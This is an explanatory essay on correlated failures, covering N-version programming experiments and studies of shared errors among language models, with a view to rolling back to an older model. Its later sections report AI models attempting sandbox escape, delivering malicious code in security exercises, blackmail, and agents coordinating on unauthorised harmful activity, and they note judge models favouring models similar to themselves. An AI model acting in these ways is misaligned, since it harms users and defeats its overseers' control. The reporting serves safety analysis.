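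The calculations for a main system and a backup assume perfect switching, so users see a failure only when both fail. If the main system's failure goes undetected, the backup never gets the request, and the chance that it would also have failed makes no difference.

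## Experiments with separately written versions of a program

The theory explains why separately written programs may fail together, but not how often they do. To measure that, researchers since the 1980s have asked many programmers, and recently many AI coding agents, to write the same program, and have then run every version on the same inputs.

The experiments tested N-version programming, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis proposed in 1978. Engineers already protected hardware by installing several copies of a part, since the copies seldom wear out at the same moment. Identical copies of a program don't give this protection because, as Avižienis points out, copying software also copies its dormant faults, so the versions have to be different programs. The method's "fundamental conjecture", as Avižienis called it, was that independent programming efforts would rarely lead to similar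 errors at the same point.

On this basis, one supporter suggested that developers could buy mail-order programs from hobbyists and let the vote correct their errors. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 was using two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. Yet nobody had run an experiment designed to test whether such programs fail independently.

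### Twenty-seven versions and a million inputs

Knight and Leveson ran that experiment in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification, with instructions not to discuss it with one another. The program reads simulated radar reflections, checks 15 conditions, most of them geometric, and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile.

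Each student received 15 sample inputs with the correct outputs. A finished program had to pass 200 randomly generated acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson generated a different set for each program, because a common set would have removed the same faults from every program. They ran all 27 accepted versions on a million further inputs and compared the outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. A version failed on an input if it crashed or got any of the 241 output values wrong.

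The individual programs were good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were correct on more than 99.9% of inputs. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs, about 1% of the total.

To test independence, Knight and Leveson calculated how many coincident failures to expect from these rates:

1. Let *p*ᵢ be the share of inputs on which version *i* failed. If failures are independent, the probability that no version fails on an input is *P*₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*₂₇).
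2. The probability *P*₁ that exactly one fails is the sum, over all versions, of the probability that this version fails and the other 26 do not.
3. The probability that two or more fail is *P* = 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁.
4. If *K* is the number of coincident failures observed in *n* tests, then *z* = (*K* − *nP*)/√(*nP*(1 − *P*)) gives the distance between the observed and expected numbers, in standard deviations.

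If the versions had failed independently, more than one would have failed on about 127 inputs, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Knight and Leveson observed 1,255 such inputs, which gave a *z* of 100.51. A value above 2.33 is enough to reject independence at the 99% level. On two of the inputs, eight versions failed.

These totals combine pairs that differ greatly. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs. The table shows how well five of the Irvine versions would have worked as its backup.

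| Backup | Failures in a million tests | Failures on the 323 inputs that version 8 got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Version 20 | 936 | 323 (100%) |
| Version 26 | 883 | 110 (34%) |
| Version 25 | 97 | 94 (29%) |
| Version 22 | 9,656 | 36 (11%) |
| Version 24 | 260 | 0 |

Version 22 was the least reliable program in the experiment, but it would have been a better backup for version 8 than version 20, which was right on 99.9% of inputs. Version 22 would have given the right answer on 89% of the inputs where version 8 failed, while version 20 would have been useless on them.

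Across all possible pairs, the published counts imply that when one version failed on an input, the other also failed about 1.8% of the time, roughly 26 times the average failure rate of 0.07%. The calculation that assumed independent failures was therefore badly wrong, but a randomly chosen backup would still have handled about 98% of the inputs it took over. Both facts matter in the dispute that followed.

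### Why the programs failed together

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the 27 programs, and about half involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but not with the limited precision the programs used, so their programs gave wrong answers in borderline cases.

Another shared mistake was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle between the lines from one point to the other two. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second possibility. This oversight caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, because the rest of each program was different, but the first version failed whenever the second did.

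Mistakes that only one programmer made were often more ordinary. One programmer typed the wrong variable in a list of coordinates, which made the program fail on 1,297 inputs. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and testing may catch many slips of this kind but miss the misunderstandings that programmers share. If so, the faults that remain in a finished program are more likely to be shared than the ones its developers removed.

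Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, found that some programs with apparently unrelated errors still failed on the same inputs, because certain special cases caused difficulty in several parts of the problem. *Software reliability experiments data analysis and investigation*, which examined 20 other programs, also found that both related and unrelated errors could make programs fail together. Searching two programs for a common fault is therefore not a reliable way to tell whether they will fail on the same inputs.

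Knight and Leveson doubted that the specification had caused the shared mistakes, even though every programmer had used it. They had rewritten it after an earlier project exposed its ambiguities, and the shared mistakes they examined were errors of geometry and arithmetic. They didn't test this by giving programmers different specifications.

### The objections and the reply

Most of the criticism came from Avižienis and his former students at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). They objected that the programmers were students, that nobody had imposed a disciplined development process, that 200 tests were too few, and that the problem was too small. Knight and Leveson answered the objections one at a time in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first presenting their results.

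The UCLA experiments had also used students. In the latest one, the students worked in pairs and received a full-time salary over a summer, but Knight and Leveson could not see why that would stop them making the same mistakes. One participant in Knight and Leveson's own experiment had more than ten years of professional experience, and that person's program failed on the same inputs as one by a student with none. The Shape of Code notes that later studies with human programmers found much lower error rates and suggests that the use of students explains the difference. That would affect how often the programs failed, but not necessarily whether they failed together.

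On discipline and testing, Knight and Leveson replied that the students had tested their own programs before the 200 acceptance tests, which served only to keep unsuitable programs out of the experiment. The students' programs had an average failure rate of 0.07%, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, although Knight and Leveson conceded that the UCLA inputs may have been chosen to be difficult. They also cited Shimeall and Leveson's study of eight programs, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused the correlated failures.

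The critics also cited their own experiment, in which six UCLA teams wrote a flight-control program in six languages. Of the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson answered that this result counted faults, whereas a voting system depends on whether failures coincide. Nobody had tested the UCLA programs for independence. The teams had also worked from a 64-page specification that prescribed the algorithms in detail, which left less room for the programs to differ than the 6-page specification in the 1986 experiment did.

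The objection that one small problem proves little was fair, and Knight and Leveson had themselves written in 1986 that their result might not extend to other programs. The best answer came from a larger experiment for NASA, described in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (1991), in which sixty programmers from four universities developed and certified 20 versions of an aerospace program. Again, the versions did not fail independently. John Kelly, one of the critics, was in the group that reached this conclusion.

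Knight and Leveson's reply is not neutral, since they were defending their own work. But the critics offered no measurements to support their central claim that a stricter process would have produced independent failures. The NASA teams followed a process close to the one at UCLA and still produced programs that failed together. Better discipline may make coincident failures rarer, but nobody in the dispute had measured this with a controlled comparison.

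### Does voting pay without independence?

A system that combines several versions of a program can be much better than a single program even when the versions' failures are far from independent. In 1997, Les Hatton used this to defend N-version programming, arguing that three programs of ordinary quality and a vote would be more reliable than one program developed with the whole budget, and that the advantage would grow as programs improved.

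The 1986 data support the first part of his argument. Littlewood and colleagues calculated that, on average, a single version failed on about 698 inputs in a million, while a majority vote among three versions failed on about 37. A single program would therefore have to be 19 times as reliable as the average one to match the vote. The published failure rates imply that the vote would have failed on only about one input in a million if the versions had failed independently, so dependence between their failures removed most of the theoretical benefit.

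Hatton's claim about the future is weaker. To imitate a better development process, Littlewood and colleagues removed the worst of the 27 versions one by one and recalculated the benefit. It fell from 19-fold to 7-fold after four removals, then rose to 59-fold after ten, so the trend broadly favoured Hatton. The NASA programs showed the opposite trend. Researchers had run them in six conditions, some simulating broken sensors, and the programs were much more reliable in some than in others.

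| Failures per million inputs, single version | Failures per million inputs, vote among three | Improvement from voting |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 18 | 2.1 times |
| 73 | 17 | 4.3 times |
| 83 | 17 | 4.9 times |
| 472 | 140 | 3.4 times |
| 6,387 | 100 | 64 times |
| 28,928 | 2,400 | 12 times |

In the three conditions where single versions did best, the vote still failed on 17 or 18 inputs in a million. Most of these failures were apparently shared by the versions, so voting could not remove them. Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge that neither experiment was designed to answer this question, but because the two trends were opposite, a developer cannot assume that the benefit will grow.

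The disagreement was also about cost. *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) argues that N-version programming improves reliability, but by too little to be cost-effective compared with other kinds of fault tolerance. It cites a 2001 article by Lui Sha, who almost always preferred that a team with limited time write one reliable program rather than three to vote between. This was a serious objection when people wrote every version, since a third cost about as much as the first, but AI coding agents have since made extra versions cheap.

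### The experiment repeated with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment in June 2026 for *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to five coding tools (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) running a total of 23 models, and asked for the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed 200 acceptance tests. Most of the other 21 failed in obvious ways; 12 produced no usable program and five crashed immediately.

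The 48 accepted versions then ran on a million inputs, and 27 of them never failed, including all the accepted programs written with Codex. The other 21 failed together far more often than independence would predict. Ron and colleagues observed 429 coincident failures, compared with an expected 115 (*z* = 29.2).

That ratio of 3.7 understates the dependence. One program failed on 10,469 inputs, so many that some of its failures would coincide with those of other programs by chance. Without it, the expected number of coincidences would fall from 115 to about 30. The observed number would still be at least 419, because the versions in each programming language, taken separately, failed together on 419 inputs.

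The 21 faulty versions form 210 pairs, and in 121 of these both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. This is possible only if 16 versions share one set of failures and two others share a second set. In 81 of the 121 pairs, the two programs were written in different languages, and in 87 they were written with different tools. Prokop, a NASA engineer, quotes an earlier conclusion by Brilliant and colleagues that using different programming languages would do little to reduce such faults, and the coding agents' results agree with it.

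The most common mistake arose mainly in two of the 15 conditions, where the program has to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct method is to find the smallest circle that contains the points, but many programs calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three and can be much larger. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 5, while the circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the permitted radius is 6, the points fit, but the faulty program reports that they don't.

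Other failures came from a specification that allowed two ways of measuring an angle. The two are equivalent in exact arithmetic but gave different answers once the program rounded its comparisons, as with the cosines in 1986. Coding agents had trouble with borderline geometry, as students had forty years earlier.

The acceptance tests gave little protection against such a fault, because a program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests. If an operator had put one of the 16 versions that failed identically into service, 15 of the 47 possible backups would have failed every time they were needed, and 27 would never have failed at all.

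Ron and colleagues also tested all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the individual programs. They consider this strong evidence that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

Much of that improvement came from outvoting one bad program. If a developer discarded the version with 10,469 failures, the remaining single programs would average 173 failures, not far above the 131 achieved by voting. No group of three failed more than 419 times, so voting protected against choosing the worst program. Voting could not help when two or three members of the group had confused the same circles, because they formed a majority for the wrong answer.

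### How much of the possible gain voting achieves

One radar program cannot represent all software. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, by Nogueira and colleagues (July 2026), covers 224 programming-contest problems. Twelve models wrote solutions in five languages, with three prompt styles and five attempts at each combination. The study kept only solutions that passed three basic tests.

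Nogueira and colleagues wanted to separate the benefit of voting from the quality of the individual programs. A vote among excellent programs will do well even if the vote itself contributes nothing. Their measure, redundancy effectiveness, compares the gain that voting achieved with the gain that independent failures would have allowed:

effectiveness = (*R*vote − *R*single) / (*R*independent − *R*single).

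Here *R* is the proportion of problems for which every test is passed. *R*single is the average for the individual programs, and *R*vote is the result for the majority. To estimate *R*independent, they use each program's pass rate to calculate the chance that a majority would pass one test if failures were independent, then raise this chance to the power of the number of tests.

Suppose three programs each fail 2 of 20 tests. None of them solves the problem alone, so *R*single is 0. With a pass rate of 0.9, the chance that at least two of the three pass a given test is

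0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972,

and the chance that the majority passes all 20 is 0.972²⁰, or about 0.57. If all three programs fail the same two tests, the vote fails as well and gains nothing. If they fail six different tests, the vote passes everything. Nogueira and colleagues add up the actual gains over many such groups and divide by the sum of the possible ones, so a result of 1 means voting did as well as it would have with independent failures.

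| Where the programs in a group came from | Effectiveness, three programs | Effectiveness, five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| At least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same programming language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| At least two languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The average single program solved 88% of problems, and a vote among five solved 91%. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have solved about 95%, so voting achieved 44% of the possible gain (an effectiveness of 0.44). Adding a fourth and fifth program hardly changed this share, and slightly reduced it when all the programs came from one model. Changing the prompt made very little difference.

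The choice of models mattered more. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose failures overlapped least, reached a score of 0.69 with five programs. Two weaker models, Ministral 3 and the smallest Qwen2.5-Coder, had a negative score, so voting between their programs was worse than using one of them. No combination beat the best model, GPT-OSS, which solved 98% of problems on its own. Groups that combined it with GPT-4.1 mini solved 97%. An operator with one clearly better model can lose reliability by letting others outvote it.

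Nogueira and colleagues also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand and found that different failures often had a common cause. In one problem, a program had to decide whether values on a grid were connected. The 34 partly correct solutions failed in 16 different patterns, but most shared the weakness of relying on totals, such as the size of the grid, instead of examining where the values were. Counting shared failures on a limited set of tests can therefore make two programs look more different than they are.

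These figures probably don't apply to the strongest models of late 2026. The study left out the largest systems and included older models such as Claude 3 Haiku. It also excluded problems that most solutions got right or nearly right. In the study, the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, which gives some hope for falling back to a different developer's model. But separate attempts by the same strong model still tended to fail on the same tests, especially on extreme inputs such as the largest size a problem allowed.

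### From programs to AI models

Of these measurements, the one for programs from a single model is the closest to a rollback. But those programs were repeated attempts by one version, and an older version might differ more from its successor than two such attempts differ from each other. The older version might also be worse in general. The experiments do show that writing programs separately, in different languages and with different tools, is not enough to make them fail independently. There is even less reason to expect independent failures from versions of a model that share a base and training data.

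The sizes of the effects in these experiments don't carry over to chatbots. An average program in the two radar experiments failed on fewer than one input in 1,000, and a program that failed on an input would normally fail on it every time. A chatbot may misbehave much more often, and not every time it gets the same prompt. Researchers could also tell exactly when a radar program was wrong, whereas chatbots can give different but equally good advice, so there may be no majority answer.

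Sha's objection about cost applies less to a rollback. A developer has to pay for a second program to be written, but an earlier checkpoint already exists and costs almost nothing to store, so it may be worth keeping even if it fails in many of the same cases as the main system.

The experiments also expose a problem for operators who want to use the backup to check the main system. Some supporters of N-version programming proposed running two versions on large numbers of tests and assuming that the output was correct whenever they agreed. In the 2026 experiment, 16 of the programs written by coding agents had identical failures. If their wrong answers also matched, comparing any two of these programs would have revealed none of those failures. The researchers could detect them because they had a trusted reference program, which the operator of a chatbot usually lacks.

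## How often language models make the same mistakes

In studies of language models, the answer key to a multiple-choice test can replace the trusted reference program used in the radar experiments. Public leaderboards have recorded the answers of hundreds of models, so researchers can check which models got the same questions wrong and whether they gave the same wrong answer.

### Why raw agreement misleads

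Two accurate models give the same answer to most questions because both are usually right, so their rate of agreement is a poor measure of how often they make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two models that each answer 90% of questions correctly. Even if their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on at least 81% of questions, because both will be right on that many. For two models with 50% accuracy, the minimum is 25%.

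One way to correct for this is to consider only the questions that both models got wrong and measure how often they chose the same wrong answer, which is their agreement when both err. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would match a third of the time.

Goel and colleagues instead subtract the agreement that chance would produce. Their measure is called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA. Suppose the models have accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂ and each question has *k* options. If their mistakes are unrelated, they give the same answer with probability

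*c*expected = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)/(*k* − 1).

The first term covers questions that both get right, and the second covers questions on which they happen to choose the same wrong option. If *c*observed is the share of questions on which they actually gave the same answer, then

CAPA = (*c*observed − *c*expected) / (1 − *c*expected).

A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means they always give the same answer. The full version uses the probability each model assigns to every option, so it can distinguish a confident choice from a near tie.

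The table shows these measures for five invented pairs of models, each tested on 1,000 four-option questions. The last column shows the conditional failure rate when one model serves as a backup for the other.

| Pair | Accuracy of each model | Questions both got wrong | Same answer overall | Same answer when both err | CAPA | Conditional failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: accurate models, unrelated mistakes | 90% | 10 | 81% | 33% | 0 | 10% |
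| B: weaker models, unrelated mistakes | 70% | 90 | 52% | 33% | 0 | 30% |
| C: unrelated failures, matching wrong answers | 70% | 90 | 57% | 90% | 0.11 | 30% |
| D: same hard questions, unrelated wrong answers | 70% | 210 | 68% | 33% | 0.33 | 70% |
| E: same hard questions, matching wrong answers | 70% | 210 | 80% | 90% | 0.58 | 70% |

Pairs A and E agree about equally often overall, but the models in pair A fail independently, while those in pair E mostly fail together. How often two models give the same answer when both are wrong can also mislead. In pair C they do so 90% of the time, yet either model would make a fair backup for the other because it correctly answers 70% of the questions the other gets wrong. In pair D, the wrong answers match only as often as chance predicts, but a backup would fail on 70% of the questions it took over.

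Most published figures measure how often two models' wrong answers match. This matters when an operator compares the models' answers to catch mistakes, or takes a vote, because identical wrong answers look like confirmation. An operator who needs a right answer from a backup needs to know how often the backup is also wrong when the main model is wrong, whether or not their answers match, and these figures don't measure that.

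### Hundreds of models on the same questions

The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used two leaderboards. Stanford's Helm had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options each. The leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, most with ten options.

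When two models on Helm were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choices. Every pair on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on Helm chose the same wrong answer more often than random choices would.

Kim and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how much each shared feature adds to this agreement when the others are held constant. The table gives the effects in percentage points. A standard deviation measures how widely the models are spread around the average.

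| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | – |
| Difference in size one standard deviation larger | −2.2 | – |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.6 |

On Helm, the accuracy of two models had a much larger effect on how often they made the same mistakes than whether they came from the same company. The regression predicts that two models of average accuracy from the same company will give the same wrong answer to 62% of the questions they both get wrong. For two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, it predicts 74%. An operator who replaces one leading model with a competitor's may therefore see more of the same mistakes than the change of supplier suggests.

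Models from different companies can also make nearly all the same mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of Helm's questions, and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A customer who kept one as a backup for the other would have gained almost nothing on questions like these.

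In another test, closer to ordinary work, 20 models scored how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. Humans had rated some of the same résumés, and their ratings served as the standard. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the differences between the models' scores and the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. The correlation was not clearly different for pairs from the same company.

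In a simulation based on these scores, each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had chosen independently, only 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so not every shared rejection was a mistake. But an applicant whom one model wrongly rejected could not count on the other 19 firms to judge them independently.

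### Better models make more similar mistakes

Using CAPA, Goel and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes on two broad sets of questions, MMLU-Pro and Big Bench Hard. They sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in its group.

Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions. They were testing whether better models make more similar mistakes because they fail mainly on hard questions, which lead every model to the same errors. Similarity increased more with capability among models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that common post-training methods may contribute. Their preliminary analysis also suggests that switching to a different architecture, such as Mamba, may not be enough to make models'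 mistakes differ.

As models improve, their CAPA can rise even while they fail together less often. Suppose two models improve from 70% to 90% accuracy while their failures go from unrelated to half shared. The number of questions both get wrong falls from 90 in 1,000 to 50. But the share of the main model's failures that the backup also gets wrong rises from 30% to 50%, so the backup handles a smaller proportion of them.

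The study of programming-contest solutions in the previous section seemed to find the opposite, since stronger models' failures overlapped less with other models' failures. The two results need not conflict, because that study measured whether programs failed the same tests, while CAPA also rises when two models that are both wrong give the same answer, as in pair C. The pattern may also differ between writing programs and answering exam questions.

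Similar mistakes also make it harder to choose a backup by asking one model to grade others. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether the free-text answers of 39 models were correct, without giving the judges the right answers. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67% of the time, although the Qwen model was actually correct 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. Kim and colleagues also found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. An operator who lets the main model grade candidate backups therefore risks picking the one most likely to repeat the main model's mistakes.

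### Is a different model family enough?

Two studies from late 2026 looked for better guides to shared failure than the name of a company or model family. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open models from five families on true and false claims from five datasets. They counted false agreements, in which both models accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the rate of false agreement is

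*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

As in Littlewood and Miller's formula, the first term is the rate expected if failures were independent, and the second is the increase due to dependence. Suppose the main model and its backup each accept 20% of false claims, with a correlation of 0.36. The backup then accepts 49% of the false claims that the main model accepted. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers that share to 41%. Halving the backup's error rate to 10%, with the correlation still at 0.36, helps more in this example, lowering the share to 32%.

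The researchers used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to tell true claims from false ones using a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, but the share of false claims that both models' probes labeled true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so an operator would learn much more from testing a particular pair than from checking whether the two models belong to the same family.

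Two families had only one model each, and both models were less accurate than average, which made pairs from different families look worse. When Gorbett and colleagues left those two families out, the correlation was still lower across families, but the gain in false agreement was at most about one percentage point.

They also tested whether probes, which read a model's internal activity, would expose mistakes that its written answers share with another model's. When probes and written answers accepted claims equally often, probes reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%. Almost all of this reduction came from the probes' greater accuracy. Their errors were at least as correlated as those of the written answers (0.28 versus 0.25). When the more accurate of two probes accepted a false claim, the other also accepted it in about 60% of cases, which is the kind of conditional failure rate an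 operator needs.

The same study offers a partial check for shared errors that operators can use without an answer key. The operator gives both models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72." If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models accepted in their written answers were false, but the check could establish only lower bounds of 2% to 11%.

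Tieman and Markou tried to predict shared mistakes from how differently two models write. They collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, and used a standard file compressor to compare them:

1. The compressor reduces two models' responses to the same prompt, first separately and then joined together. If the joined text compresses much better, the responses have a lot of structure in common.
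2. The researchers repeat this after randomly shuffling the characters in each response. Any similarity that remains must come from the length of the responses and the mix of characters.
3. They subtract what the shuffled text predicts, which leaves a score for how differently the two models put their text together.

Model pairs with a higher score gave the same wrong answer less often on all ten benchmarks, after the researchers allowed for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The average correlation was −0.22, which leaves most of the variation between pairs unexplained, and it weakened to −0.13 and −0.11 with better measures of meaning. Differences in the meaning of responses did not predict fewer shared mistakes once the score was held constant.

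Combining models that wrote differently had a small but consistent benefit. Tieman and Markou selected the 200 groups of five models that differed most in how they wrote, and compared them with groups of similar accuracy. Majority votes in the selected groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 in the others, and were wrong less often on every benchmark.

Tieman and Markou regard provider and family labels as weak guides to whether models make mistakes independently, but they base this view on work by Kim, Goel and their colleagues. Tieman and Markou's own closest test of the idea used PhyloLM, a method that infers how closely models are related from the first four characters of their responses. For 30 of the models, PhyloLM's results did not help predict shared mistakes. The test may understate the method's usefulness, because the first few characters of a chatbot's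 response are often a standard opening.

### One version and the next

None of these four studies was designed to measure how often successive versions of a model fail together, the figure that matters most for a rollback. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, so that models trained from one another would not distort the trend.

The closest figure for a chatbot and its retrained successor comes from Kim and colleagues, who found that Meta's Llama 3.2 90B Vision and Llama 3.1 70B gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the Helm questions that both got wrong. The pair is still a poor match for that case because the newer model can process images and builds on a related language-only model. The figure also doesn't measure how often one model was right when the other was wrong.

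On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the regression predicts that an otherwise average pair of models with the same company and architecture will give the same wrong answer to 54% of the questions both get wrong, compared with 40% for a pair that shares neither. Consecutive versions of a model usually share both, and often their training data, so they probably match more than 54% of the time. This is an inference from other kinds of pairs, and retraining a model specifically to correct its predecessor's mistakes could make their errors less similar. Researchers could measure the similarity using existing answers from leaderboards that include several versions of one model.

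### Wrong answer keys and misleading questions

Some of the shared mistakes may be errors in the tests. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly appear to make the same mistake. This affects accurate models most, because they make few real mistakes and the false ones are a larger share of their total.

Suppose the answer key for 1,000 four-option questions lists a wrong answer as correct on 20 of them, and two models' real mistakes are unrelated. If each model is really wrong on 30% of questions, the two give the same answer in 38% of the cases where both are marked wrong, a little above the correct figure of 33%. If each is really wrong on 5%, that figure is 87%. CAPA rises from 0.03 to 0.26, although it should be 0 in both cases. A few errors in the key can therefore make more accurate models appear to share more of their mistakes, which is the trend that Kim, Goel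 and their colleagues reported.

Wrong answer keys are unlikely to explain all of the shared mistakes. They have little effect on the results for models that make many real mistakes, as many did on MMLU-Pro, and the trend held in every subject category that Goel and colleagues examined. The models' written answers also had an error correlation of 0.28 on a dataset of simple curated statements that Gorbett and colleagues included, which had almost no labelling errors. For the most accurate models, though, a high figure for shared mistakes isn't reliable unless someone has checked a sample of the questions by hand.

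Kim's baseline and CAPA treat all wrong options as equally likely, but models choose plausible wrong answers more often than absurd ones. Tieman and Markou found that different models' wrong answers matched up to 3.2 times as often as this assumption predicts. They therefore estimated the expected rate of matches for each question from the wrong answers of all the other models.

That correction works for comparing pairs of models, but it also removes any mistake that most models share. If 30 of 38 models fall for the same misconception, a pair that shares it doesn't stand out, but an operator using that pair as main model and backup would still have two models that mislead the user. Shared mistakes on ambiguous questions matter too, because users also send ambiguous requests, and only mistakes that come from a wrong answer key leave the user unharmed.

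### From exam mistakes to misbehaviour

Operators roll back models more often for flattery, deception or recklessness than for wrong exam answers. These four studies measured errors on questions, claims and résumés, so they give no direct evidence on whether models that share such errors also share misbehaviour. Tieman and Markou leave tool-using agents to future work.

Models with the same pretraining data may acquire both the same misconceptions and the same bad tendencies, as Anthropic believes happened with blackmail. Tieman and Markou illustrate how near-identical agents can fail together with a 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of AI agents coordinated on unauthorised harmful activity and few refused. The attack provides little evidence about agents built on different versions.

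Post-training can change how a model behaves without changing much of what it knows. In AISI's exercises, Claude Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code far less often than Mythos 5, even though the two models are closely related and would probably make many of the same mistakes on exams. Conversely, models from four different companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google) all misbehaved during security tests.

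Tests of the misbehaviour itself are more informative, even when they give only each model's average rate, because two models cannot fail together more often than the better-behaved one fails. In AISI's exercises, Claude Opus 4.8 tried to deliver malicious code in 8% of runs and Mythos 5 in 60%. Even if every attempt by Opus 4.8 coincided with one by Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 would have repeated only 13% of Mythos 5's failures. In Anthropic's sandbox test, Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs and Opus 4.8 in 35%, so Opus 4.8 could have repeated up to 59% of Mythos 5's failures.

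## When rolling back helps and how to check beforehand

If Opus 4.8 could have repeated at most 59% of Mythos 5's failures in the sandbox test, it would have avoided at least 41% of them. An operator might reasonably switch back for a reduction of that size, even though Opus 4.8 also tries to leave its sandbox. The operator still needs to know whether the rollback removed the fault or only reduced the harm, because a remaining fault needs repair.

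### Removing a fault and reducing harm

Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a day in which a bad answer could hurt someone. The new version gives a bad answer in 2% of them and the old version in 0.8%. Rolling back would cut the number of bad answers from 20,000 a day to 8,000.

If the versions are otherwise equal, the operator should revert immediately, because every hour of delay causes about 500 avoidable failures. But if the operator then closes the incident, the old version will cause another 240,000 failures over the next 30 days.

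The figure of 12,000 is a net reduction in failures. If the old version fails only in conversations that the new one also gets wrong, the rollback spares 12,000 users and harms nobody new. If the two fail independently, the old version repeats only 160 of the 20,000 failures but adds 7,840 in conversations that the new version would have handled. The net reduction is the same, but thousands of people who had no trouble with the new version will now have some.

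An older version may also do less damage because it is less capable. Järviniemi and colleagues found that when Opus 4.8 did not complete an attack in AISI's exercises, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles rather than harm to others. They think this may partly explain why the more capable Mythos 5 attacked more often than Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 also often reached the limit on how much text it could process, so its attack rate of 8% might have been higher in longer tests. Rolling back to Opus 4.8 would have reduced harm under those conditions, but an operator could lose some of that benefit by then giving it easier access to outside systems.

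### When going back worked, and when it could not

One of the clearest successes of rolling back came in 2022, when Google trained PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters. Chowdhery and colleagues reported in *PaLM* (2022) that the training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, jumped suddenly on about 20 occasions. The engineers went back to a checkpoint from about 100 steps before the jump and skipped roughly 200 to 500 batches of data. The loss did not jump again at the same point.

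This worked because the engineers tracked the loss throughout training, so they could tell when the trouble began and which checkpoint came before it. They also skipped some of the data when they resumed training. Training on the same batches from a different checkpoint caused no jump, so the data was not bad in itself. The jump occurred only when a model with particular weights trained on particular batches, so skipping those batches was enough to prevent it.

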